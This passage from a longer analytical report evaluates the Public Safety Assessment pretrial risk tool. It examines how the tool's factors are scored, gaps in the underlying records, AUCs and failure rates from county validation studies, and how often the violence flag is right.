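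The comparison may also contain a mistake. An appendix to the county evaluation lists the PSA's points but omits the 3 new-arrest points for a pending charge and the 1 violence point for a prior conviction. This could be a harmless printing error. But if the researchers used that list to score people, they left out the item worth the most points on the new-arrest scale, and the PSA's AUC of 0.67 is probably too low.

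At most, the King County figures show that a local tool with many more items ranks people somewhat better than the PSA does. Some of that gain may well come from the interview, since a person's housing and work probably have some bearing on whether they come to court.

Interviews limit how many people staff can assess, however, so a court may reasonably accept slightly less accurate scores in order to have one for everyone. King County's staff assessed 28,093 of the 51,063 people who were eligible, or 55 percent. Even among the people they assessed, staff recorded education as unknown for 47 percent and the last use of opioids as unknown for 76 percent. Multnomah County had used a version of Virginia's pretrial tool that required answers to three interview questions. According to Lovins and Magnuson, those three questions alone limited how many people staff could assess, while judges wanted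 scores for as many as possible. The county switched to the PSA in June 2023 so that it could screen every adult booked into its jail. The foundation reported in 2014 that dropping the interview had freed staff in Kentucky to spend more time on supervision.

### What the factors measure

Apart from age, every factor depends on what police, prosecutors and judges did as well as on what the person did.

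A pending charge adds 3 new-arrest points, as many as a misdemeanour conviction and a jail sentence together, although no court has found the person guilty. It predicts well because someone arrested while an earlier case is open has usually just been rearrested before trial, which is the outcome the scale is meant to predict. But the earlier charge may be unfounded. A charge that prosecutors drop before the new arrest adds no points, but the points stay if they drop it even a day later, because APPR has staff score the person's status at the time of the arrest.

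Local rules also affect what counts as pending. Some jurisdictions consider a case finished when the person pleads guilty, and others only at sentencing. A person who has pleaded guilty to a first misdemeanour and is awaiting sentencing therefore gets 1 new-arrest point for a conviction under the first rule, or 3 for a pending charge under the second.

The current charge affects only the violence points, but it can determine whether someone gets the violence flag. If police had booked the 22-year-old for a violent offence instead of shoplifting, he would have had 4 points and the flag. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) examined what happens when the booking charge does not hold up. They explain that police in San Francisco choose that charge with almost no oversight, so an officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person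 for three. Staff complete the PSA within 24 hours, but prosecutors take about 48 to decide what to file.

The researchers studied 1,916 assessments of the public defender's clients from a pilot in 2016 and 2017. In about 27 percent of them, charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter. Most of the nine factors did not contribute to this troubling figure. San Francisco was using the DMF, which raised the recommended level of supervision for some booking charges and ruled out release for others.

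How many of those charges were unfair is also debatable. A prosecutor may drop a well-founded charge as part of a plea deal or because a witness does not turn up. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that convictions are an imperfect standard, but point out that the error can also go in the other direction, since an inflated charge can pressure someone into a worse plea. APPR's remedy is for staff to update the PSA if prosecutors change a charge from violent to nonviolent or the reverse, which helps only if the judge has not yet decided.

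Under the scoring manual, a missed court date counts if the court responded with a warrant or a summons, even when no record shows that the person knew about the hearing. It still counts if the person says they were in hospital, although staff can pass that on to the judge. Staff count missed dates by case, so someone who has two cases before the same judge at the same hour and doesn't appear has two missed dates and gets 4 FTA points instead of 2.

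One judge's decision to detain someone before trial can raise the score that the next judge sees. A past sentence of 14 days or more adds 2 new-arrest points, even if the sentence was "time served". Suppose a woman cannot pay bail, spends three weeks in jail, and pleads guilty to a misdemeanour in return for a sentence of time served. At her next arrest she will have 3 extra new-arrest points, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the sentence. If she had gone home to await trial, she might have fought the charge and won. Lum and colleagues cite several studies that found that detention leads people to plead guilty to charges they would otherwise have escaped.

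The factors can still predict arrests. If police patrol a neighbourhood heavily, its residents will probably have longer records and a greater chance of future arrest, so the records will predict the arrests. But the score is misleading when a judge treats it as a measure of how a person behaves. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, Black defendants were more likely than others to be classed as high risk. The research organisation MDRC concluded that it was impossible to know how much of the difference reflected real risk and how much reflected bias in past records.

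### Convictions that never expire

The PSA gives less weight to a missed court date once it is more than two years old, but it does not discount old convictions or sentences. A conviction from 1990 adds as many points as one from last month, even if the legislature has since reduced the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour, or if the person was 17 at the time and the state would now treat them as a juvenile.

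A 45-year-old man whose only previous trouble with the law was at age 20, when he was convicted of a violent felony and a misdemeanour and sent to prison, would still have 5 new-arrest points. Each conviction adds 1 point, the felony adds another because it was violent, and the prison sentence adds 2. That total gives him a score of 4. If the PSA counted only the past ten years, he would have no points and a score of 1.

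Research on job applicants suggests that the lower score may be more accurate. *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) found that the risk of a new conviction falls the longer a person goes without one, until the old record no longer predicts anything. That study was about employers' background checks, though, and its finding may not hold for people who have just been arrested again.

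DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on the PSA in *How long is long enough*. They used jail admissions from a large jurisdiction in the Southeast and rescored people on the new-arrest scale, counting only criminal history from a recent period, which they varied from one year to ten. With the shorter histories, a smaller share of people scored high, and the scale predicted new arrests as well as before. The share of Black people who scored high also fell, according to APPR's summary.

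Ignoring old convictions can only take points away, so the fall in high scores was inevitable. But the researchers could not have known in advance that the scale would predict just as well. This suggests that in this jurisdiction the old convictions added points to the scale without improving its predictions. One possible reason is that older people have had more time to accumulate convictions, while their risk of arrest has generally been falling. A lifetime count therefore gives extra points to many people whose risk is low.

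The study covers one jurisdiction and one of the three scales, so other places would need to repeat it. Reducing the share of Black people with high scores would not necessarily narrow the gap between groups, since the share of white people with high scores may fall too. If such a change moved many people from a 5 to a 4, the arrest rate among people with a 4 would change, and courts would need to recalculate the likelihoods they print beside the scores.

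For now, no county can make the change by itself, because APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids users to alter the factors, their definitions or their points. The rule makes sense, since a county that changed the table could no longer rely on studies from other places, but it also means any correction has to come from the foundation.

### Errors and gaps in the records

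The sums are easy enough to do by hand, but APPR prohibits this in actual cases. Courts must use software to calculate the scores and check regularly that staff are scoring cases and reporting the results correctly.

The San Francisco study gives some idea of how often the calculation goes wrong. Lum and colleagues recomputed the violence flag for 1,916 cases and matched the original form in all but about 13, or 99.3 percent. But they took the criminal history from the forms themselves, so they could not have caught errors caused by staff overlooking a conviction.

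Finding and reading the records is the harder part, and the rules have also needed clarifying. The foundation's 2016 list refers to a charge pending at the time of the *offence*, and Multnomah County's 2026 report still uses that wording. The 2022 edition of APPR's scoring manual specifies the time of the *arrest*. Suppose someone committed a theft in January, was charged with something else in March, and was arrested for the theft in June. If the March charge was still pending in June, it would count under the 2022 wording but not under the 2016 wording. APPR allows places that had already validated the PSA to keep the 2020 rules, so two courts may score the same record differently.

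Records from other states are a larger worry. In King County, 23 percent of the people in the PRINS study had convictions from outside Washington. APPR requires staff to search for such records and tells them not to complete a PSA if the state or national database is down. But the entries they find are often incomplete. When staff cannot tell whether an out-of-state charge is still open, they must leave it out. They count a conviction as nonviolent if they cannot tell whether the offence was violent, and normally as a misdemeanour if they cannot tell whether it was a felony.

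These rules give the person the benefit of the doubt, which is appropriate for someone the law presumes innocent. With these rules, gaps in the records also tend to make scores too low, particularly for people who have moved between states. If the 22-year-old's pending charge were in another state and staff could not confirm that it was still open, he would lose 3 new-arrest points, and his score would drop from 5 to 3.

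## Local validation studies of missed court dates and new arrests

Researchers have compared PSA scores with later behaviour in more than a dozen states, counties and cities. Several of these places are in Georgia, Illinois, Washington, New Mexico and South Dakota, which supplied no state or county court records for the PSA's development. Results from those states are a much harder test of the tool than the development data were.

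### From jail bookings to an AUC

The research institute RTI International tested the PSA on old cases from Fulton County, Georgia, which contains most of Atlanta, while the county was still deciding whether to adopt it. The study, *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Fulton County, Georgia* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023), began with all 51,867 bookings into the county jail in 2017 and 2018. The researchers removed 10,517 that did not involve an adult awaiting trial on a new charge, such as bookings for probation violations, and another 7,446, mostly because they could find no matching court case. Of the remaining 33,904 people, 13,695 stayed in custody, leaving 20,209 whom the researchers could track after release.

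The researchers looked up each person's nine factors in jail, court and criminal history records and calculated the scores the person would have received. They then searched the records up to the end of 2019 for missed court dates and new arrests, and calculated the failure rate at each score and the AUC.

Where a court already uses the PSA, researchers can study the scores that staff gave to judges, which tests the tool as people use it, including any mistakes they make. But the judges saw those scores and may have ordered closer supervision for people with high ones. If the supervision worked, the scores will look less accurate than they were. Both kinds of study also have the problem of leaving out people whom judges detained.

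The results also depend on what researchers count as a failure and whose records they search. In *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) of Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab counted a missed court date only if the court issued a bench warrant, and a new arrest only if the charge could lead to jail. They asked the Illinois State Police for statewide arrest records in May 2020 but were still waiting in October, so they used the county's own records. As a result, a person released in McLean County and arrested in Chicago was counted as having no new arrest.

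For *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) received 53,268 cases from six New Mexico judicial districts but had to drop most of them because of poor jail records. Release logs were missing for at least 40 percent of cases, and many of the rest were handwritten or badly scanned. The researchers kept 10,872 cases, all felonies, from two districts. Three-quarters of these came from the Thirteenth District, which covers Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia Counties, although the study is subtitled a statewide validation.

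The researchers looked up cases by hand and compared the outcomes with the state's court database. The two agreed in 99 percent of cases on missed court dates and 93 percent on new arrests. The researchers write that they excluded people who stayed in custody, but their table of the sample lists only 83 percent as released before trial. If the other 17 percent were in jail throughout, they had no chance to miss court or be arrested again, and the true share of released people who missed court would be about 29 percent instead of the published 24.

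### The main results

The table shows five studies that report both AUCs and outcome rates by score. Scores run from 1 to 6, and each rate is the percentage of people with that score who had the outcome.

| Place and years | Cases | FTA AUC | Missed court, by score (%) | New-arrest AUC | Arrested, by score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton County, Georgia, 2017–18 | 20,209 | 0.62 | 9, 16, 21, 21, 24, 39 | 0.65 | 13, 20, 29, 36, 45, 52 |
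| Thurston County, Washington, 2017–18 | 3,066 | 0.67 | 10, 11, 19, 29, 36, 40 | 0.68 | 6, 7, 13, 22, 26, 30 |
| McLean County, Illinois, 2016–20 | 6,345 | 0.70 | 9 at score 1, 52 at score 6 | 0.67 | 4 at score 1, 30 at score 6 |
| New Mexico, two districts, 2019–24 | 10,872 | 0.71 | 10, 17, 27, 37, 50, 52 | 0.68 | 8, 12, 20, 28, 34, 40 |
| Pennington County, South Dakota, 2018–21 | 4,570 | 0.55 | 33, 31, 36, 36, 43, 41 | 0.63 | 14, 25, 31, 39, 49, 50 |

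(The Fulton report prints 20.8 percent for new arrests at a score of 2, but its own counts give 20.3.)

The new-arrest rate rises with every score in all five places. The rate of missed court dates does too, except in Pennington County, although some of the increases are tiny.

The Thurston County figures come from *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Thurston County, Washington* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023). In a companion report, also from 2023 and with the same title apart from the county's name, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues got weaker results in neighboring Pierce County, where they studied 4,111 released people facing felony charges in 2017 and 2018. APPR gives the new-arrest AUC as 0.61 and describes the AUC for missed court dates as "a bit lower". APPR recommends that the county test the FTA score again if it adopts the PSA.

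The most recent study covers Multnomah County, Oregon, from June 2023 to December 2025. Lovins and Magnuson used the first assessment of each person whose case had closed, or 7,077 of the county's 34,920 assessments. The FTA score had an AUC of 0.63 overall, but only 0.59 among people charged with felonies. Lovins and Magnuson suggest this is because felony cases last longer and involve more hearings, which gives everyone more chances to miss one. That may be true in Multnomah County, but the New Mexico sample is all felony cases and has the highest FTA AUC in the table.

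Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, also uses the PSA only for felonies. A 2021 University of New Mexico study of 10,289 cases there found an AUC of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new arrests. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found little change.

Arnold Ventures paid for the Fulton, Pierce and Thurston studies. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank Virginia Bersch, who had presented the PSA to officials in North Carolina in 2016, for her "insights, feedback, and direction". The results do not suggest that the funder's involvement made the tool look more accurate. Pierce County's results are among the weakest, while the New Mexico researchers, who worked for the state's court administration, reported some of the strongest.

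### Pennington County's missing failures

The lowest AUC in the table probably reflects Pennington County's record-keeping as much as the PSA. In *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) concluded that the FTA score performed so poorly that the county should stop using it to set release conditions. They thought the county might still use the score to decide whom to offer voluntary help in getting to court. The study had funding from the MacArthur Foundation, which had no connection with the PSA's development.

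But the county's staff record only a person's first failure. If police arrest someone in March and the person misses court in April, the data show an arrest and no missed date. This affects high scorers most, because the FTA and new-arrest scales share several factors and people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Many high scorers who miss court will therefore have been arrested first, so their missed dates aren't recorded and the FTA rate at the top of the scale looks too low.

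One kind of failure probably hid the other often, because both were common. Staff recorded a missed court date in 37 percent of cases and an arrest in another 37 percent. If no case can have both, only 26 percent ended without a failure. The report's summary gives that share as "about two-thirds", which cannot be right if the recording rule is as the researchers describe it.

The researchers' choice of sample may have made things worse. They started with 20,326 cases and dropped 8,320 that were still open. People who miss court and never come back tend to have open cases, so this probably removed some of the clearest examples of what the FTA score is meant to predict. They also had to leave out everyone assigned bail, because the data did not show who had paid it.

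None of this proves that the FTA score works in Pennington County. The pattern also differed sharply between white and Native American defendants, which the recording rule alone may not explain. The researchers rightly don't treat their study as final. As they recommend, a county that wants to know whether the score works should start by recording every failure to appear.

### What "fair" and "good" mean

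Zottola and colleagues label AUCs with cutoffs that Sarah Desmarais, one of the study's authors, developed with Jay Singh for risk tools in criminal justice:

- below 0.55 is poor
- 0.55 to 0.63 is fair
- 0.64 to 0.70 is good
- 0.71 and above is excellent

An AUC of 0.65 is therefore "good", but researchers do not use these words consistently. Severson and colleagues cite the same source but call 0.65 "fair" and anything from 0.56 to 0.63 poor. Greiner and colleagues call 0.65 "moderate" evidence that a tool is valid. In Fulton County, DeMichele and colleagues placed AUCs of 0.62 and 0.65 in the fair range, but APPR's summary of their study calls the 0.65 "good". Because the labels vary, readers need the number itself to interpret them.

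The cutoffs are also based on how other tools perform, not on how accurate a tool must be to meet a judge's needs. Lovins and Magnuson note that most criminal justice tools have AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 and that higher values are rare. A tool rated "good" therefore does about as well as the better tools in a field where prediction is difficult.

Some studies are easier to compare by label, since APPR and Zottola and colleagues summarise them that way:

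- **Kentucky:** in the first independent validation, by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues in 2018, both scores were good.
- **Kane County, Illinois:** the Harvard team used over 13,000 cases from 2016 to 2019. The FTA score was good and the new-arrest score fair.
- **Volusia County, Florida:** Brittain, Georges and Martin (2021), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, studied 15,931 people assessed in 2016 and 2017. The FTA score was fair and the new-arrest score good.
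- **Lucas County, Ohio:** the results were the same as in Volusia County. Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped design the PSA, was one of the researchers.
- **Los Angeles County:** both scores were excellent in Hess and Turner (2020), *Validation of the PSA in Los Angeles County*.
- **San Francisco:** both scores were only fair.

The Harvard team's validation in Harris County, Texas, is one of the largest, with more than 60,000 cases from July 2017 to December 2019, but sources disagree about its results. APPR reports that the FTA score was fair and the new-arrest score good, while Zottola and colleagues' table lists the FTA score as good and the new-arrest score as fair. APPR also writes that low scorers were three to five times more likely to succeed than high scorers. This must be a mistake. If 90 percent of low scorers succeeded, even a ratio of three would mean that only 30 percent of high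 scorers did, which is far worse than in any other county. Presumably high scorers were three to five times as likely to fail.

California will probably produce more of these studies than any other state, because a 2019 law, Senate Bill 36, requires pretrial agencies that use a risk tool to validate it. The law led to the County of Sacramento's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) and the Judicial Council of California's report of the same name on Sonoma County (2023). Much of the period that both reports cover fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, so their failure rates may not hold in ordinary years.

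### What 0.65 means for two people

In a footnote, DeMichele and colleagues say that an AUC of 0.65 means a randomly chosen released person with a new arrest in the Fulton County data has a 65 percent chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen released person without one. That is not quite right, because the PSA has only six scores and many pairs of people have the same score.

The counts in their report give a more exact answer. The arrested person had the higher score in 55 percent of pairs, the lower score in 25 percent, and the same score in 20 percent. Counting half of the ties as higher scores gives 55 + 10 = 65 percent.

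So someone who used the PSA to guess which of the two was arrested, and tossed a coin when the scores were equal, would be right about 65 times in 100. This is better than chance, but the PSA would still give the wrong person the higher score in a quarter of pairs.

### The same score in two counties

The PSA ranks people by risk about equally well in Fulton and Thurston Counties, but people with the same score were arrested at very different rates. Police arrested 52 percent of people with the maximum new-arrest score of 6 in Fulton County and 30 percent in Thurston County. A person with a score of 3 in Fulton County was about as likely to be arrested as a person with a score of 6 in Thurston County.

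Logistic regression, which the developers used to set the points, also shows how this can happen. When the score is the only factor, the equation has two numbers, the odds of arrest at the lowest score and the amount by which each extra point multiplies those odds. The AUC depends mainly on the multiplier and on how widely the scores are spread. Changing the starting odds raises or lowers everyone's chance of arrest but barely affects the AUC.

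Each extra point on the new-arrest scale multiplied the odds of arrest by about 1.5 in Fulton, Thurston and McLean Counties, even though the three places are very different. But the odds at a score of 1 differed, at 748 to 4,950 (0.15) in Fulton County and 32 to 509 (0.06) in Thurston County. Multiplying each by 1.5 five times gives odds of about 1.15 and 0.48 at a score of 6, or probabilities of 53 and 32 percent, which are close to the actual arrest rates.

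(The Thurston report describes this as a 50 percent increase in the *probability* of arrest with each point, and APPR repeats it. If that were correct, the arrest rate there would have climbed from 6 percent at a score of 1 to 45 percent at a score of 6, when it actually reached 30.)

The FTA score had nearly the same AUC in the two New Mexico districts, 0.704 in the First District, which includes Santa Fe, and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. But only 65 percent of people in the First District came to all their court dates, compared with 79 percent in the Thirteenth. Part of this gap arose because FTA scores were higher in the First District, by about half a point on average among everyone assessed. In the combined sample, each point added roughly 8 percentage points to the rate of missed court dates. The difference in scores would therefore explain only about 4 of the 14 percentage points between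 the districts, and the rest must come from something the PSA does not measure.

Rates of missed court dates and new arrests may differ between counties for many reasons. Pierce County officials told the RTI team that their courts had required people to attend unusually many hearings and had since reduced the number. Someone with ten court dates has more chances to miss one than someone with three. A slow court also leaves people on release for longer, so police have more time to arrest them. The samples also included different kinds of cases. Pierce County's consisted of felony defendants, 29 percent of whom were arrested again, whereas Thurston County's included cases from its lower courts and had a rearrest rate of 17 percent.

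Outcomes for released people with the highest new-arrest score, 6, can differ widely from place to place. In New Jersey in 2018, prosecutors brought new charges against 53 percent of them, according to APPR's summary of a report by the state's courts. In Kentucky's first six months with the PSA, the arrest rate at that score was 23 percent.

How well individual factors predict missed court dates also varies from place to place. In McLean County, missed court dates in the past two years were more strongly correlated with missing court again than the whole FTA score was. This suggests that adding the other factors, or converting points to a six-point scale, lost some useful information. Severson and colleagues found almost the reverse in New Mexico. When they ranked the FTA factors with two machine-learning methods, missed dates from *more* than two years ago came first and recent ones came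 near the bottom. The PSA gives 1 point for the older dates and up to 4 for recent ones. Rankings like the New Mexico ones are unreliable when factors overlap, as these two do, but the contrast still deserves attention.

Age predicts outcomes just as inconsistently. It was the strongest predictor of new arrests in the two New Mexico districts, but in neighbouring Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found that the PSA's age factors predicted almost nothing.

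Counties cannot change the PSA's points, but RTI plans to study whether a version adapted to a single jurisdiction would be more accurate and less biased, according to APPR's *Why It Matters*. The advantage of a national table is that a court can use it without doing local research first. A county of 20,000 people may never have enough cases to set its own points reliably. It needs far fewer cases to measure how often people with each existing score miss court or are arrested again, and this would correct the larger of the two problems.

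### Scores that fail to separate people

In Fulton County, 21.0 percent of people with an FTA score of 3 missed court, compared with 21.4 percent of people with a 4. The sample is large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points. In the development data, the difference was 11 points.

Several other neighbouring scores are just as hard to tell apart:

- **Top of the FTA scale:** people with a 5 and people with a 6 missed court at nearly the same rate in New Mexico (50.0 and 51.5 percent) and Multnomah County (43.6 and 43.2 percent). In McLean County, the difference could have been due to chance.
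- **Bottom of the FTA scale:** scores of 1 and 2 were only a point apart in Thurston County, and the difference was not statistically significant in McLean County.
- **Top of the new-arrest scale:** the Harvard team found no significant difference between scores of 4 and 5 in Kane County, or between 5 and 6.

Some of this is noise, since only 372 people in Fulton County and 406 in Thurston County had an FTA score of 6. But the top of the FTA scale separates people poorly in too many places for noise to be the whole explanation. A score of 6 requires all 7 possible points, so someone with two recent missed dates who loses one point, for instance by having no pending charge, gets a 5. People with either score usually have a long history of missing court, so their similar behavior is not surprising.

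These small differences matter when a county attaches consequences to them. In the sample matrix from Calaveras County, each point above 4 on the new-arrest score can move a person to a stricter level. If the county's arrest rates resembled Kane County's, those points might not reflect much difference in risk. A county can avoid this by putting scores with similar arrest rates in the same level.

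Uneven steps have little effect on the AUC, because most of the pairs of defendants it compares are several scores apart or far from the flat part of the scale. A tool can therefore have a respectable AUC even if some of its dividing lines between scores are in the wrong place, which is a good reason to publish failure rates at every score.

### A steady rise and a wide overlap

Defenders of the PSA emphasise its consistent results. APPR argues that agreement among so many studies should give officials confidence in the tool, provided they combine it with professional judgement. Zottola and colleagues' table supports this argument. It covers eleven places in eight states besides Pennington County, and neither score falls below "fair" in any of them. Groups with high scores nearly always fail more often than groups with low ones, often by a factor of four or more. A tool that merely reflected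 quirks in its development data would not separate these groups so consistently in other places.

Critics can use the same data to question how well the scores distinguish the people who fail from the people who don't. In Fulton County, police arrested 4,946 of the released people. Of these, 2,009 had new-arrest scores of 1 or 2, and 784 had scores of 5 or 6. Low scorers outnumbered high scorers among those arrested because many more of the released people had low scores.

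Detaining every high scorer would therefore have prevented the arrests of at most 16 percent of the people who were arrested after release. It would also have jailed 895 people with the same scores who were not arrested. In McLean County, Greiner and colleagues found that no PSA score or factor had a correlation with its outcome above 0.35, which they note few social scientists would call strong. In Volusia County, Brittain and colleagues similarly found that both scores predicted failure "fairly well" but left much about why people miss court or get arrested unexplained.

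Both sides are right about the numbers, and which side's point matters more depends on how a court uses the scores. The steady rise justifies sending extra reminders to people with high FTA scores, since a reminder costs little and does no harm to someone who would have come anyway. The overlap is a serious objection to detaining someone because of a score. Most people with the highest new-arrest score in Thurston County, McLean County and New Mexico were not arrested again, and neither were about half of those in Fulton and Pennington Counties.

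As Greiner and colleagues point out, a validation study cannot show whether a county is better off with a risk tool than without one. Fulton County's judges did not have the PSA, yet the people they detained would have had an average new-arrest score of 3.3, compared with 2.5 for those they released. This suggests that judges can already distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people to some degree. They also detained 4,354 people with scores of 1 or 2, which the RTI team sees as an opportunity for the PSA to improve decisions, though some of those people may have faced serious charges or had histories that the PSA does not count.

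## How often the violence flag is right

The flag is the only information the PSA gives a judge about the risk of violence. When Harris County adopted the tool, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation wrote that it would flag defendants who present "an elevated risk of committing a violent crime". A judge cannot tell from that wording whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent.

In the development data, it was much closer to 5. Stanford Law School's fact sheet gives the share of people who had a new violent arrest at each of the six levels behind the flag.

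| Level | Points | Flag | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | No | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2 | No | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3 | No | 3.9% |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 4.3% |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 6.1% |
| 6 | 6–7 | Yes | 11.1% |

The rate of new violent arrests rises at every level, so the scale ranks people in the right order. But the flag starts at level 4, where the rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher than at level 3, the smallest increase on the scale. From level 5 to level 6, the rate rises by 5 points. Even at level 6, 89 people in 100 had no new violent arrest.

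Suppose police arrest a 19-year-old for punching someone, in a county that counts this as a violent offence. He has no convictions, but an earlier shoplifting charge is still pending. He gets 2 points for the violent charge, 1 for being under 21 and 1 for the pending charge. That makes 4, so he gets the flag, although about 96 in 100 people at his level had no new violent arrest. If he were 21, or if prosecutors had dropped the shoplifting charge before his arrest, he would have 3 points and no flag.

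The point for a defendant's age may not be justified everywhere, because age predicts violent arrests as unevenly as it predicts arrests in general. Severson and colleagues found it the best predictor in two New Mexico districts, but *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* found no significant correlation for the age item.

### Ten thousand people in Harris County

According to APPR's summary of the Harvard team's study of Harris County, 10.2 percent of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.6 percent of the others. The summary does not give the share of people flagged, but in other places it has been between 7 and 17 percent, so 10 percent is a reasonable assumption. With that share, the rates give the following numbers for 10,000 released people.

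| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |
| No flag | 324 | 8,676 | 9,000 |
| All | 426 | 9,574 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,000 flagged people, 898 had no new violent arrest. That proportion is the same whatever share of people had the flag. The flag also missed 324 of the 426 people who had a new violent arrest, or about three-quarters. That figure would be 82 percent if 7 percent of people had the flag, and 63 percent if 17 percent did.

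The flag produces false positives mostly because violent arrests are rare. It marks 24 percent of the people who had a violent arrest (102 of 426) and 9.4 percent of the people who did not (898 of 9,574), so it is about 2.5 times as common in the first group. Among all 10,000 people, the odds of a violent arrest are 426 to 9,574, or about 1 to 22. Among flagged people, the odds are about 2.5 times as high, or roughly 1 to 9. For a flagged person to be more likely than not to have a violent arrest, the flag would have to be over 22 times as common among people who had one as among people who did not.

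A much better flag would have nearly the same problem. A flag that marked 70 percent of the people who went on to have a violent arrest and 20 percent of the rest would have an AUC of 0.75, which is excellent by the usual labels. In Harris County, it would mark about 298 people who had a violent arrest and 1,915 who did not, so 87 percent of its flags would still be wrong.

It would miss far fewer people, though, 128 instead of 324, so the rarity of violence explains the PSA's false positives but not its misses. It would miss fewer partly because it would flag more than twice as many people as the PSA does, and partly because it would be more accurate.

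### Results elsewhere

The pattern is similar in four other places. The share of violent arrests that the flag missed and McLean County's flagged share are calculated from the published rates.

| Place | People with the flag | Violent arrest, flag | Violent arrest, no flag | Violent arrests missed | AUC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean County, Illinois | about 15% | 13% | 4% | about 65% | 0.61 |
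| New Mexico, two districts | 13% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 72% | 0.58 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 17% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 7% | 10.1% | 5.8% | 89% | 0.52 |

Flagged people had more violent arrests than unflagged people in every place studied, but at least 87 percent of flagged people had none. The flag was also the least accurate of the PSA's three results in each place.

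Greiner and colleagues describe the McLean County flag's AUC as weak evidence that the flag is valid, but they describe the regression results, including a tripling of risk among flagged people, as strong evidence. Both descriptions are fair because the tripling compares flagged people with unflagged people, while the AUC also reflects how few people receive the flag.

In Multnomah County, if one person who had a violent arrest is paired with one who did not, both or neither have the flag in about 84 percent of pairs, usually neither. Only the person with the violent arrest has it in 11 percent of pairs, and only the other person has it in 6 percent. With ties counted as half, that gives an AUC of 0.52. Lovins and Magnuson class this as "no evidence" of reliable prediction, which is a little harsh. The gap between 10.1 and 5.8 percent, which they acknowledge, is unlikely to be due to chance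 in a sample of 7,077, but it is little help in telling individuals apart.

Having few violent arrests to study makes the flag's AUC less precise but does not lower it, although researchers often blame the low AUC on the rarity of violence. Bernalillo County had 1,072 cases with a new violent arrest, enough to place the flag's AUC between 0.55 and 0.59 with 99 percent confidence.

A better explanation, which the New Mexico researchers also give, is that the flag reduces six levels to a yes or no. In Bernalillo County, the full scale, which the court's software already calculates, was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.623 compared with 0.571 for the flag.

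This also explains why RTI's studies look more favourable. APPR reports violence AUCs of 0.65 in Fulton County, 0.66 in Pierce County and 0.64 in Thurston County, where violent arrests were rarest (4.2 percent). Those figures are for the six-level scale, so they overstate how much information a judge gets from the flag alone.

(A footnote in the Bernalillo County study says that the flag begins at level 5, which contradicts APPR's table. It is probably a slip. If the scored items were unrelated to one another, a cutoff at level 4 would flag about 19 percent of the county's cases and a cutoff at level 5 about 6 percent. The actual figure was 17 percent.)

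### What counts as a violent arrest

Unflagged people in Multnomah County had a violent arrest rate of 5.8 percent, higher than that of people at level 4 in the development data. Flagged people in McLean County and the two New Mexico districts had a higher rate than people at level 6 in those data. Some of the difference may come from what each place counts as violent. Multnomah County's list includes hazing and giving sexually explicit material to a child. Skog and Lacoe explain in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the PSA's definition covers any attempt to injure someone, so it includes misdemeanour battery, which California's penal code does not class as violent.

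A broad list of violent offences makes the outcome more common, so the flag is right more often, but many of the arrests it correctly predicts are for fairly minor offences. In Bernalillo County, the most serious new charge was a violent one in 1,074 cases. Of these, 403 were misdemeanours or petty misdemeanours, and only 108 were first- or second-degree felonies. Even if all 108 of those felony cases had involved people among the 3,785 the county flagged, 97 percent of flagged people would not have faced such a charge.

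### Attention or detention

A defender of the flag can reply that it is useful if judges look harder at the flagged cases, because it picks out a group with nearly three times the usual risk, even though it can't be expected to pick out people who will probably be violent. In the Harris County example, a judge with time to study 1,000 of the 10,000 files closely would find 102 of the people later arrested for violence by choosing the flagged files, and about 43 by choosing at random. The judge might then notice a threat in the police report and order the person to stay away from the victim.

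This is a good argument, but it does not support detaining people because of the flag. To prevent violent arrests among the 1,000 flagged people, the county would have to jail about ten people for each one who would have had a violent arrest. Three-quarters of the people with violent arrests would still be free. Close supervision would also burden the 898 flagged people who would have had no violent arrest, though much less than jail would.

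The absence of a flag should not reassure a judge much either, because it lowers the estimated risk in Harris County only from 4.3 percent to 3.6 percent.

The violence flag adds some information to the current charge, which the judge can already see in the file. Nearly everyone who gets the flag faces a violent charge, but many people facing a violent charge don't get the flag. In Bernalillo County, 8,900 people faced a violent charge and 3,785 had the flag. The flag's correlation with violent arrest was 0.082, compared with 0.058 for the charge alone, though both are very weak.

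### What release matrices do with the flag

The usual release matrix doesn't include the violence flag, so two people with the same failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores fall in the same cell even if only one of them is flagged.

The 19-year-old in the earlier example has an FTA score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 4. If his charge were a felony, Bernalillo County's matrix would recommend releasing him at the third of its four monitoring levels. It would recommend the same level for a 19-year-old charged with a nonviolent felony who had the same pending charge and no flag. Until April 2023, the matrix's strictest boxes read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". The county replaced this with the fourth monitoring level because it intended the matrix to be used only after a judge had decided to release the defendant.

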